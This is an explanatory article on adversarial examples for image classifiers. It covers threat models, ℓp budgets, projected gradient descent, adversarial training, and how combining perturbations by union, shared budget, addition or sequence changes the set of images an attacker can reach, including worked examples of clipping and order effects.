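# Adversarial perturbations applied in sequence and adversarial perturbations added together

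## Adversarial examples, threat models and attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model err while the correct label stays the same. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return a label, and most of it studies one kind of change at a time, such as faint noise on the pixels or a small rotation. An attacker can also combine several kinds of change, by adding them together or by applying one to the output of another, and these combinations need not be equally dangerous. Comparing them requires defining some terms, especially "attack", which the literature uses for three different things.

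### One image and one classifier

The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007. For their classifier, GoogLeNet, this was the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Nobody can see the difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture.

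Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs, to explain how a small perturbation can cause a large change in a model's output. Adding a perturbation η shifts the sum by w·η. If the attacker sets every entry of η to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the corresponding weight, the shift is εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Each input changes by only ε however large the image is, but the shift grows with n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. If the values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, the sum moves by about 96m, as much as if the attacker had changed 96 inputs with average-sized weights from 0 to 1. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

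### The threat model

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) sets out two conditions for an adversarial example: the classifier must change its answer, and the new image must look similar to the original. A computer can check whether the answer changed, but visual similarity has no agreed formula, so researchers use an explicit rule instead.

That rule is the threat model. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, define it as a function that takes an image and returns the set of altered images the attacker may produce from it. Call this the reachable set, R(x). Security researchers often mean more by the term: *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes the attacker's goals and knowledge as well as capabilities. Here the goal is any wrong label, and the attacker can usually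 read the model's weights, so that the capabilities are what varies. The same paper points out that without a threat model a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. (An attacker with no limits can replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.)

The most common reachable sets are balls around the original image. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values. Three ways of measuring its size are in use:

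$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The ℓp ball of radius ε is then

$$B_p(x,\varepsilon)=\{x+\delta:\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

For an image of two pixels, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball a disc and the ℓ∞ ball a square. Each ball's radius is the attacker's budget. For ℓ∞ noise, typical budgets are 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. Papers that count pixel values from 0 to 255 write the same CIFAR-10 budget as ε = 8.

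For CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, neither ball contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 norm of that change is about 1.74, far above the ℓ2 budget. A change of 0.5 to a single value is within the ℓ2 budget but about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

### Changes that are not pixel noise

A camera that someone tilts by a few degrees does not add noise to a picture. For rotation and translation (RT for short), Engstrom and colleagues move the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to a new position (u′, v′), where

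$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v.$$

The attacker picks a rotation angle and two shifts. The new pixel positions rarely fall exactly on the grid, so the software blends neighbouring values (bilinear interpolation). It fills the empty corners with black.

Semantic perturbations use few parameters to alter a visible property of the image. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) uses five of them, with the following formulas and budgets. "Clip" means setting any value outside the valid range to the nearest end of that range.

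| Perturbation | What happens to the image | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | hue becomes clip(hue + h), on a colour wheel from 0 to 2π | h from −π to π |
| Saturation | saturation becomes clip(s · saturation), between 0 and 1 | s from 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | every pixel value becomes clip(x + b), between 0 and 1 | b from −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | every pixel value becomes clip(c · x), between 0 and 1 | c from 0.7 to 1.3 |
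| Rotation | pixels turn about the centre by θ | θ from −10° to 10° |

The hue budget of half a turn in either direction hardly limits the attacker. Brightness is strictly a form of additive noise, since it adds the same b everywhere, but it is a different kind of perturbation because the attacker chooses one number instead of 3,072. At b = 0.2, its ℓ∞ size is also more than six times the 8/255 that attackers get for noise. Contrast adds (c − 1)x, which depends on the image, so bright pixels change a lot and black pixels do not change. As defined here, it also darkens the picture when c is below 1.

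An ℓp ball large enough to contain an image's rotations would also contain heavy noise that destroys the picture. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, it would contain a uniformly grey square. Even a small shift can produce a large ℓp distance. If a 32-by-32 colour image with a black left half and a white right half is shifted one pixel to the right, one column turns from white to black, and 96 values change by 1 each. The picture looks the same to a person, but the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the usual budget, and the ℓ2 distance is 9.8, about twenty times the usual budget. Rotation moves edges throughout the image, and moves them further the more distant they are from the centre; a turn of 10° moves a corner pixel of a CIFAR-10 image almost four pixels. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) makes the same point with a handwritten digit, plotting the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances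 against the shift.

### Clipping

Pixel values range from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling. If an attack pushes a value outside this range, the result is not a valid image. The standard remedy, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, is to clip the value to the range. The reachable set for ℓ∞ noise is therefore the part of the ℓ∞ ball inside the valid range, so a white pixel, for example, can only get darker.

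Clipping also destroys information. Brightening two pixels with values 0.85 and 0.95 by 0.2 clips both to 1. Darkening them by 0.2 then leaves both at 0.8, and no later step can recover the original difference between them.

### Projected gradient descent

A threat model fixes which images the attacker may use, and the attacker still has to find a bad one among them. The loss L(θ, x, y) helps here. It is a number that is high when a model with weights θ does badly on image x with correct label y, and its gradient with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises it. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε in that direction, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the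 update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the image to the nearest point of the reachable set. For ℓ∞ noise the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
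4. Cut every value back to within ε of its original, and then to the valid pixel range.
5. Go back to step 2 until the steps run out. Optionally, repeat everything from a new random start and keep the worst result.

If a pixel has value 100 and the perturbation budget is 8, its allowed range is 92 to 108. If the attack starts the pixel at 103 and takes steps of 2 while the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. A pixel with value 250 would stop at 255, the maximum the image format allows. In practice, the gradient's sign can flip between steps because all the other pixels are also changing, which is why many small steps usually make a stronger attack than a single large one.

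The same procedure works on the parameters of a semantic perturbation, such as the rotation angle or the brightness shift. Hsiung and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameter, take a step, and clip the parameter to its interval. For rotation, they use ten steps of 2.5° each in their tests.

### Three meanings of "attack"

When a paper reports accuracy "under a rotation attack", "attack" may mean the allowed set (all rotations up to 30°), the transformation (turning the pixels about the centre) or the search (PGD over the angle). Jordan and colleagues usefully give each its own column in their list of attacks. For rotation, the entries are an angle of at most π/24, rotation about the centre, and PGD.

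How robust a network appears can depend heavily on the search method used to attack it. Engstrom and colleagues held the set and the transformation fixed, with rotations up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, and ran three searches against an ordinarily trained network with 92.62% accuracy on unaltered images. A gradient method with 200 steps reduced accuracy to 62.69%. Trying ten random settings and keeping the worst reduced it to 20.13%, and trying a grid of 775 settings (31 angles for each of 25 shifts) reduced it to 2.80%. The gradient method alone would therefore have made the network seem far more robust than it was. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the gradient method's weakness to the shape of the loss, which as a function of angle and shift has many low peaks where such a method gets stuck.

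ℓ∞ noise is kinder to gradient methods. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Even so, the search left its mark on their 2017 CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8: accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. An unsuccessful search proves nothing about the images it never tried, so accuracy under any particular search is an upper bound on accuracy against the whole set. The field's standard test is now AutoAttack, an ensemble of four searches. By the count of Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 93.6% on unaltered images.

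An attack's allowed set can also exclude images that its transformation could produce. Besides rotations, Jordan and colleagues use "flows", which move every pixel by its own displacement. A flow can reproduce any rotation, but their budget limits flows to 1.6 pixels along either axis. A rotation by π/24 (7.5°), which they allow, moves the corners of a CIFAR-10 image by more than 2 pixels, so the same altered image is allowed as a rotation but not as a flow.

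### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate looks only at the images that the model got right to begin with, and gives the share of those that the attack turns into errors. Hence

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

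Hsiung and colleagues report both attack success rate and robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ noise. The model classifies 870 of 1,000 test images correctly. PGD succeeds on 38.6% of those 870, about 336, which leaves 534 correct, or 53.4% of the 1,000. The reported robust accuracy is 53.5%, and rounding accounts for the difference.

For rotation, the formula is slightly off. The same model has an attack success rate of 9.3%, which implies a robust accuracy of 78.9%, but the reported figure is 79.5%. The attack probably corrects, by accident, a few images that the model had misclassified. A true worst-case attack would not do this, because it could choose a rotation of 0° and keep the original error. Gaps of this size are harmless, but the formula is exact only when the attacker may also leave the image unchanged.

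Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. In the same tables, one model has 82.3% clean accuracy, and PGD succeeds on 48.2% of the images it classifies correctly. Another has 71.6% clean accuracy, and PGD succeeds on 41.4%. The second model is clearly more robust by attack success rate, but the first has slightly higher robust accuracy (42.7% to 41.9%) because it classified more images correctly before the attack.

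### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on the attacker's images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two levels, which in the notation used here is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in R(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the reachable image with the highest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on those images instead of the originals. In practice, each training step runs a few rounds of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights using the resulting images. This lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Across the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench trained against ℓ∞ noise, Bunzel puts the average drop at 7.59 percentage points relative to ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture. The protection depends on the set R(x) that the trainer chose. When Engstrom and colleagues tested MNIST networks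 with their grid of rotations and shifts, a network trained against ℓ∞ noise had 1.20% accuracy, compared with 26.02% for an ordinary network.

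## Four ways to combine two perturbations

An attacker who can rotate an image and also add noise to it might use only one of the two on any given image, or both at reduced strength, or both at full strength. If both, the noise can start from the original picture or from the rotated one. Each of these policies has its own reachable set. In its full form, the definition of a threat model by Jordan and colleagues maps a set of images to a set of images, with a single image as the simplest case. One threat model can therefore take another's output as its input, and threat models compose like any other functions. Jordan and colleagues build their attacks out of such "layers",

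$$t=t_L\circ t_{L-1}\circ\dots\circ t_1,$$

where t₁ acts first. Taken literally, the definition would admit functions that treat a group of images differently from its members. The threat models in use all work image by image: from a group, the attacker can reach whatever is reachable from some member of it.

### The four reachable sets

Let A and B be two threat models, and write A(x) for the images that A allows from x.

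**Union.** The attacker picks one perturbation type for each image:

$$A(x)\cup B(x).$$

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) describe a union adversary, which applies only one of the two perturbations to each image. The choice can vary between images, so the attacker may rotate a picture of a dog and add noise to a picture of a truck.

**Shared budget.** Write A_β for the threat model A with its budget multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1. The attacker spends a share β on A and the rest on B:

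$$\bigcup_{0\le\beta\le1}(B_{1-\beta}\circ A_\beta)(x).$$

Tramèr and Boneh also introduced this attacker, which they called the "affine adversary". For noise, scaling the budget shrinks the radius of the ball from ε to βε. For RT, they shrink the limits of 30° and 3 pixels to 30β° and 3β pixels in their experiments. Halving the rotation budget therefore halves the maximum angle, rather than blending the original image with a fully rotated copy.

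**Additive combination.** Let D_A(x) be the set of differences x′ − x between the images in A(x) and the original. The attacker takes one difference of each type, both at full budget, and adds them to x:

$$(A\oplus B)(x)=\{x+a+b:\ a\in D_A(x),\ b\in D_B(x)\}.$$

Adding every member of one set to every member of another in this way gives what geometers call the Minkowski sum.

**Sequential composition.** The attacker applies A at full budget, then applies B to the result:

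$$(B\circ A)(x)=\bigcup_{x'\in A(x)}B(x')=\{x+a+b:\ a\in D_A(x),\ b\in D_B(x+a)\}.$$

The sequential formula differs from the additive one only by using the changes that B allows from the altered image, D_B(x + a), instead of the changes that B allows from the original image, D_B(x).

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) writes out the sequence for RT followed by ℓ∞ noise. The reachable set consists of a ball of noise around each allowed rotated and shifted version of the image. The paper's search grid has 12 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 300 settings in all. On that grid, the attacker can choose from 300 balls of noise under the sequence, but from only one ball, around the original, and 300 single images under the union.

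### Which sets contain which

Suppose that both threat models allow "no change", so that x belongs to A(x) and to B(x) for every image, and that a budget of zero allows nothing else. Then

$$A(x)\cup B(x)\ \subseteq\ \bigcup_{0\le\beta\le1}(B_{1-\beta}\circ A_\beta)(x)\ \subseteq\ (B\circ A)(x).$$

The left inclusion holds because setting β to 1 gives A its full budget and B none, and setting it to 0 does the reverse. The right inclusion holds because any image allowed under a reduced budget is also allowed under the full budget. The additive combination also contains the union, since either difference can be zero. If both perturbations are noise, it contains the shared-budget set as well.

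No other containment holds in general. In particular, the sum and the sequence can each contain images that the other lacks. One example starts with an image of two grey pixels with values 0.3 and 0.6. The attacker can add noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel (more than the usual budget, but easier to follow) and multiply the contrast by any factor from 0.7 to 1.3. In the table, the shared-budget attacker changes the contrast first.

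| Altered image | One way to make it | Union | Shared budget | Sum; also contrast, then noise | Noise, then contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.39, 0.78) | contrast × 1.3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.305, 0.46) | contrast × 0.85, then noise of +0.05 and −0.05 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.31, 0.42) | contrast × 0.7, then noise of +0.1 on the left pixel | no | no | yes | yes |
| (0.11, 0.32) | contrast × 0.7, then noise of −0.1 on both | no | no | yes | no |
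| (0.52, 0.91) | noise of +0.1 on both, then contrast × 1.3 | no | no | no | yes |

When contrast is applied last, it also multiplies the noise, so noise of 0.1 becomes 0.13 in a brightened image and 0.07 in a darkened one. Noise followed by contrast can therefore produce higher pixel values than the sum of the two perturbations, but not values as low.

The assumption that "no change" is available does not always hold. A website that recompresses every uploaded photograph, for example, alters the image whether or not this helps the attacker. Noise followed by compression may not be able to produce every image that noise alone can, so the second step can leave the attacker worse off. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports such a case with ResNets, a common family of image networks, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. Attacking an already compressed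 image did disproportionate damage, while compressing an image after the attack could restore accuracy. The paper's explanation is that compressing a clean image moves it closer to a decision boundary, the border where the predicted label changes, but compressing an attacked image can remove the parts of the noise that pushed it across.

### When a sequence is a sum

For noise, the allowed changes are the same whatever image the attacker starts from. If B is noise, D_B(x + a) equals D_B(x), and the formulas for the sum and the sequence become identical. Only the last perturbation has to be additive for this. If T rotates the image and δ is noise, then

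$$x+(T(x)-x)+\delta=T(x)+\delta,$$

so "rotate, then add noise" is a sequence and a sum at once. Rowe and colleagues describe their own setting as an "addition" of noise and RT, which is loose as an account of the procedure but correct for the reachable set.

If both perturbations are additive, their order doesn't matter either. Two ℓ∞ perturbations of size at most ε reach exactly the ball of radius 2ε, because no pixel can move further than 2ε and any change within that ball splits into two equal halves, each within budget. Running a full attack at 8/255 and then another on its output, treating that output as a new original, therefore amounts to an attack at 16/255. PGD also adds one step after another, but it avoids this because it always projects onto the ball around the first image. If the two perturbations are bounded in different norms, their sums usually don't form a ball in either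 norm. For two pixels, an ℓ1 diamond plus an ℓ∞ square makes an octagon.

Clipping complicates this only for some additive perturbations. If the noise can vary freely from pixel to pixel, two steps of size at most ε can still reach any valid image within 2ε of the original when software clips the image between them, because the point halfway to that image is also valid. A brightness shift, however, changes every pixel by the same amount before clipping. In the earlier example of two bright pixels, shifts of +0.2 and −0.2 left both at 0.8, although they would have cancelled out without the clipping in between. No single brightness shift can produce (0.8, 0.8), because it keeps the two pixels different unless it pushes both to 0 or both to 1.

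Adding two spatial transformations together hardly makes sense. If an image has one white pixel on a black background, and A shifts the image right while B shifts it down, applying them in sequence moves the pixel diagonally. Adding them gives A's image plus B's image minus the original, which after clipping has two white pixels, one to the right of the original position and one below it, and neither is at the diagonal position. This is presumably why the perturbations that people add together in this literature are nearly always noise.

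### How much room each set gives

For two balls of noise, every member of the shared-budget set has the form βr₁ + (1−β)r₂, with r₁ in one ball and r₂ in the other. These points lie on straight lines between the balls and together form the convex hull of their union, the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, calculated the largest ℓp ball that fits inside the hull of an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ ball to prove guarantees for the norms in between.

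Take the ℓ2 case, with d pixel values, budgets ε₁ and ε∞, neither ball inside the other, and a ratio ε₁/ε∞ that is a whole number. Their results then give the radii

$$r_{\text{union}}=\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}},\qquad r_{\text{hull}}=\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

Tramèr and Boneh use ε∞ = 4/255 and ε₁ = 2000/255 on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072. With those budgets, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union has radius 0.14, and the largest inside the shared-budget set has radius 0.35. Other budgets can widen the gap. Croce and Hein find that the hull's radius can reach about 5.3 times the union's at this image size.

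The same calculation is possible for the sum at full budgets. In the direction of a vector u with ℓ2 length 1, the sum extends a distance of

$$\varepsilon_1\|u\|_\infty+\varepsilon_\infty\|u\|_1\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty\,\|u\|_\infty\|u\|_1}\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty},$$

where the last step uses the fact that ‖u‖∞‖u‖₁ is never less than ‖u‖₂², which is 1. So the sum contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.70, double the hull's. (All these figures ignore the limits of the pixel range.) The customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5 falls between the two. A classifier that resisted the full sum would automatically resist ℓ2 noise at 0.5, and one that resisted only the shared-budget set would have no such guarantee.

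### Images that neither perturbation reaches alone

Two perturbations that each use their full budget can change a pixel more than one can. If contrast can raise a pixel from 0.3 to 0.39 and noise can raise it by another 0.1, the pixel can reach 0.49, which is out of range for either alone. Two theorems from 2019 are more interesting because the images in their proofs do not depend on using both budgets to push the same pixel in the same direction.

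*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) studies perturbations that apply one function to every pixel, so pixels with equal values stay equal. Its theorem combines two perturbations of a greyscale image. The first multiplies every pixel by the same factor c, between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, which darkens or lightens the whole image. The second adds ℓ∞ noise of at most ε₁ to the result, where ε₂ > ε₁. If the image has at least two pixels and one of them is brighter than ε₁/ε₂, the combination can produce an image that neither perturbation can produce alone.

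The proof constructs that image by darkening every pixel by the full proportion ε₂, then raising one pixel other than the bright one by ε₁. Noise alone cannot produce this image, because the bright pixel drops by ε₂ times its value, which is more than ε₁. Multiplication alone cannot produce it either, because the bright pixel requires a factor of 1 − ε₂ and the raised pixel does not fit that factor. The image (0.31, 0.42) in the table is an example. Its right pixel fell by 0.18, too far for noise of 0.1, and the implied factors differ, at about 1.03 on the left and 0.7 on the right.

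Laidlaw and Feizi state the theorem for any set of images that contains a suitable one, but in the proof they compare the new image with a single original. The conclusion can fail for larger sets. If the set already contains every valid image, for example, no threat model can add another. The proof is sound for one original at a time, which is the case that matters for an attack.

Jordan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for noise and flow. Let noise change a pixel by at most δ, and let flow displace it by at most ε along each axis, where ε is no more than one pixel. Bilinear interpolation makes the new value a weighted average of the old one and its neighbours. A displacement of ε_h horizontally and ε_v vertically puts a total weight of

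$$\varepsilon_h+\varepsilon_v-\varepsilon_h\varepsilon_v\ \le\ 2\varepsilon$$

on the neighbours. The theorem asks for two pixels in different surroundings:

- a pixel p in a flat area, which differs from each of its eight neighbours by less than δ/(2ε);
- a pixel q at an edge, which differs from the pixel directly above, below, left or right of it by more than δ/ε.

Flow can only change p by less than 2ε · δ/(2ε) = δ, so noise can change it more. At q, a displacement straight towards the contrasting neighbour changes the value by more than ε · δ/ε = δ, which noise cannot do. Adding δ to p and displacing q this way therefore produces a combined change that neither noise nor flow can produce alone.

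With a noise budget of 8 levels out of 255 and a flow of half a pixel, p must differ from its neighbours by less than 8 levels, and q must differ from one of its neighbours by more than 16. Pixels like p can be found in a patch of sky, and pixels like q on the outline of an aeroplane. If the outline separates values of 100 and 200, half a pixel of flow changes q by 50 levels. Jordan and colleagues checked 384 random CIFAR-10 images, and every one contained pixels of both kinds. Their formal statement also allows a contrast of exactly δ/ε at q, but the proof fails in that case because flow would change q by exactly δ, which noise could match. The supporting lemma uses the strict inequality.

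Both constructions are also outside the shared-budget set, because each requires one perturbation's full budget at one pixel. This leaves no budget for the other perturbation elsewhere.

### What "simultaneous" means

Papers often use the word "simultaneous" to distinguish a sum from a sequence, which has caused some confusion. Hsiung and colleagues, whose attack applies perturbations in sequence, say that in Tramèr and Boneh's attack the perturbations are "simultaneously added to the same data sample rather than sequentially". This description fits Tramèr and Boneh's combination of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, which keeps two noise vectors on one image and updates them in alternation. But because both perturbations are additive, applying them in sequence would reach exactly the same images.

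The description does not fit ℓ∞ noise combined with RT. Tramèr and Boneh draw random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, run the ℓ∞ attack with the remaining budget on each transformed image, and keep the worst result. They therefore compute the noise using gradients from the transformed image. In their proof about linear classifiers, they also apply the RT perturbation before the noise.

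Noise comes last here, so the reachable set is a sum as well as a sequence, and one could defend Hsiung and colleagues on that basis. But an attack that really worked on the unaltered image would compute the noise and the rotation separately from that image, then add the two differences. It would search the same set, though its noise would be fitted to edges that the rotation has moved. The notation may have encouraged the misreading, because Tramèr and Boneh write every adversarial example as x + r and mention only in passing that for rotations the plus sign can stand for a more complex operation.

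The attacks do differ in budget and order. Hsiung and colleagues give each perturbation its full budget and search for the most damaging order, whereas Tramèr and Boneh split the budget and, for RT with noise, keep the order fixed. Rowe and colleagues think splitting the budget limits the attacker unreasonably, but their objection is not about whether the perturbations are applied in sequence.

"Simultaneous" can also describe the search for parameters, rather than how the perturbations act on the image. Laidlaw and Feizi write in one sentence that they apply their attacks "sequentially" and optimise the parameters of all of them "simultaneously". The image passes through the transformations one after another, and each gradient step adjusts every parameter in the chain. Jordan and colleagues use the same approach.

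Elsewhere, "simultaneous" describes the model under attack. When Tramèr and Boneh ask for models that are "simultaneously robust" to several perturbation types, or Croce and Hein prove robustness for all ℓp norms at once, they mean that a single network should withstand each type. This is robustness to a union of perturbation types, where each image carries at most one perturbation. A network with this robustness can still misclassify an image that has been rotated and then covered with noise.

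## When the order of application changes the image

Rotating a photograph and then adding noise to it usually produces a different picture from adding the same noise first and rotating afterwards. Two transformations commute if their order makes no difference. Write A(x; a) for the image that A produces from x with parameter a, which might be an angle or a contrast factor. Then A and B commute if

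$$B(A(x;a);b)=A(B(x;b);a)$$

for every image and every allowed a and b. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *CARBEN*, built a web page where visitors can drag perturbations into a different order and see how the picture and a classifier's confidence change.

An attacker who changes the order of two transformations can also change their parameters. Even if the transformations don't commute, both orders may reach the same set of images if a different angle or factor compensates for the swap. Each pair therefore raises two questions: whether swapping the order changes the image when the parameters stay fixed, and whether it changes the set of reachable images when the attacker can choose new parameters.

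### Swapping the order with fixed parameters

The table compares the two orders for six pairs of perturbations, without clipping. T(x) is the rotated image with its corners filled in black, c is the contrast factor, b is the brightness shift, and δ is the noise.

| Pair | One order | Reverse order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and noise | x + b + δ | x + δ + b | none |
| Contrast and brightness | cx + b | c(x + b) | (c − 1)b at every pixel |
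| Contrast and noise | cx + δ | c(x + δ) | (c − 1)δ |
| Rotation and contrast | cT(x) | T(cx) | none |
| Rotation and brightness | T(x) + b | T(x + b) | b in the filled corners |
| Rotation and noise | T(x) + δ | T(x) + T(δ) | δ − T(δ) |

With c = 1.3 and b = 0.2, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.85 if contrast is applied first. It becomes 0.91 if brightness is applied first, because the contrast step then multiplies the added brightness. The gap of 0.06 is nearly twice the usual noise budget of 8/255. For rotation and brightness, the order changes only the corners. A 10° rotation leaves about 7% of the frame to fill, and those areas end up black if the image is brightened first and dark grey if it is brightened last.

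Under the formulas that Hsiung and colleagues use for hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, only the order of brightness and contrast matters before clipping. Multiplying the saturation by s moves each of a pixel's three colour values v to V − s(V − v), where V is the largest of the three. Brightness adds the same amount to V and v, and contrast multiplies both by the same factor, so both commute with saturation. A hue change does not change the largest and smallest values, and it commutes with saturation, brightness and contrast.

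*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), a paper on proving that a classifier's answer cannot change under such transformations, names three steps that commute with one another: Gaussian blur, translation, and a brightness-and-contrast adjustment treated as a single step. They commute because the adjustment treats every pixel the same wherever it is, and blur depends only on pixels' relative positions, which translation does not change.

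The edges of the image are an exception. Li and colleagues fill the gap left by a shift with a mirror image, and treat two shifts in a row as equal to one shift by their sum. They note that this fails if the gap is filled with black. It also fails with mirror filling if the image has a fixed size. Shifting a row of pixels 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 one place to the right pushes the 0.4 out of the frame, and shifting back cannot recover it. Near that edge, blurring before the shift also gives a different result from blurring after it, because a later blur can't include the lost pixel.

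Rotation and translation do not commute, even in the middle of the picture. If R is a rotation about the centre and t is a shift, rotating first sends position p to Rp + t, while shifting first sends it to R(p + t) = Rp + Rt, because the shift is then rotated too. With a 3-pixel shift and a 30° rotation, the two results are about 1.6 pixels apart.

Software adds a further difference when it applies each step separately, because every step interpolates between pixels and blurs the picture slightly. Li and colleagues show that two rotations of 15° do not give quite the same image as one rotation of 30°. The formula that Engstrom and colleagues use for RT avoids the second blurring by computing the final position in one calculation, so the software interpolates only once.

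### How clipping can turn order into an error

The order of two changes can decide the label a toy classifier assigns. The classifier labels a two-pixel image "positive" if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.18. The image (0.9, 0.6) has a difference of 0.3, so the classifier correctly labels it "positive". The attacker raises the brightness by 0.2 and multiplies the contrast by 0.7, and the software clips values above 1.

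| | Contrast first | Brightness first |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0.90, 0.60) | (0.90, 0.60) |
| After the first step | (0.63, 0.42) | (1.10, 0.80), clipped to (1.00, 0.80) |
| After the second step | (0.83, 0.62) | (0.70, 0.56) |
| Difference | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Answer | positive (correct) | negative (wrong) |

Without clipping, applying brightness first would have given (0.77, 0.56), where the difference is again 0.21. Reordering would only have darkened both pixels by 0.06, which does not affect this classifier's output. Clipping causes the error because it lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. The contrast step then shrinks the remaining difference below the threshold. Neither perturbation could have caused the error alone, because within budgets of ±0.2 for brightness and 0.7 to 1.3 for contrast, brightness can reduce the difference only to 0.20 and contrast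 only to 0.21.

The contrast-first attacker can still succeed with other parameters. Raising the contrast by a factor of 1.1 gives (0.99, 0.66), and adding 0.2 then gives (1.00, 0.86) after clipping. The difference is 0.14, and the classifier errs. The resulting image differs from the one in the table but is equally damaging.

Clipping also makes order matter for pairs that would otherwise commute, such as a brightness shift and noise. Suppose a pixel has value 0.95, the brightness shift is +0.2 and the noise at that pixel is −0.03. If the brightness shift comes first, clipping holds the pixel at 1 and the noise then lowers it to 0.97. If the noise comes first, the pixel falls to 0.92, and the brightness shift then takes it to 1, which removes the noise's effect. To keep the noise in a bright sky, an attacker has to add it last.

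Clipping therefore changes a brightness-and-contrast threat model, even if the budgets are the same. Li and colleagues leave clipping out, and say that this makes it difficult to do a one-to-one comparison with Semantify-NN, an earlier method that includes clipping.

### Choosing the parameters again

Leaving clipping aside again, an attacker who applies contrast first can produce cx + b. Brightness first can produce the same image by using a smaller or larger shift, because

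$$cx+b=c\left(x+\frac{b}{c}\right).$$

Scaling contrast by c and then shifting brightness by b gives the same result as shifting by b/c before the scaling, but this substitution is possible only if b/c is within the brightness budget. At c = 1.3, a shift of 0.2 after the contrast step corresponds to a shift of 0.154 before it, so a pixel at 0.5 can reach 0.85 in either order. With a shift of 0.2 before the contrast step, the same pixel reaches 0.91. Applying contrast first can't match that value because it would require a shift of 0.26, which exceeds the budget of 0.2.

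At c = 0.7 the advantage reverses. Brightness first can now add at most 0.14 to the final image, since the contrast step shrinks whatever came before, while contrast first can still add the full 0.2. Neither reachable set contains the other. (In an image with at least two different pixel values, the attacker cannot hide the contrast factor by picking another one, because the gap between those pixels reveals it.)

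A budget is therefore ambiguous unless the paper also states the order. Li and colleagues define their transformation as brightness followed by contrast, but the formula given with their results, (1 + c)x + b, applies contrast first. With their budget of 40% for each, a pixel at 0.1 can reach 0.70 under the definition but only 0.54 under the formula.

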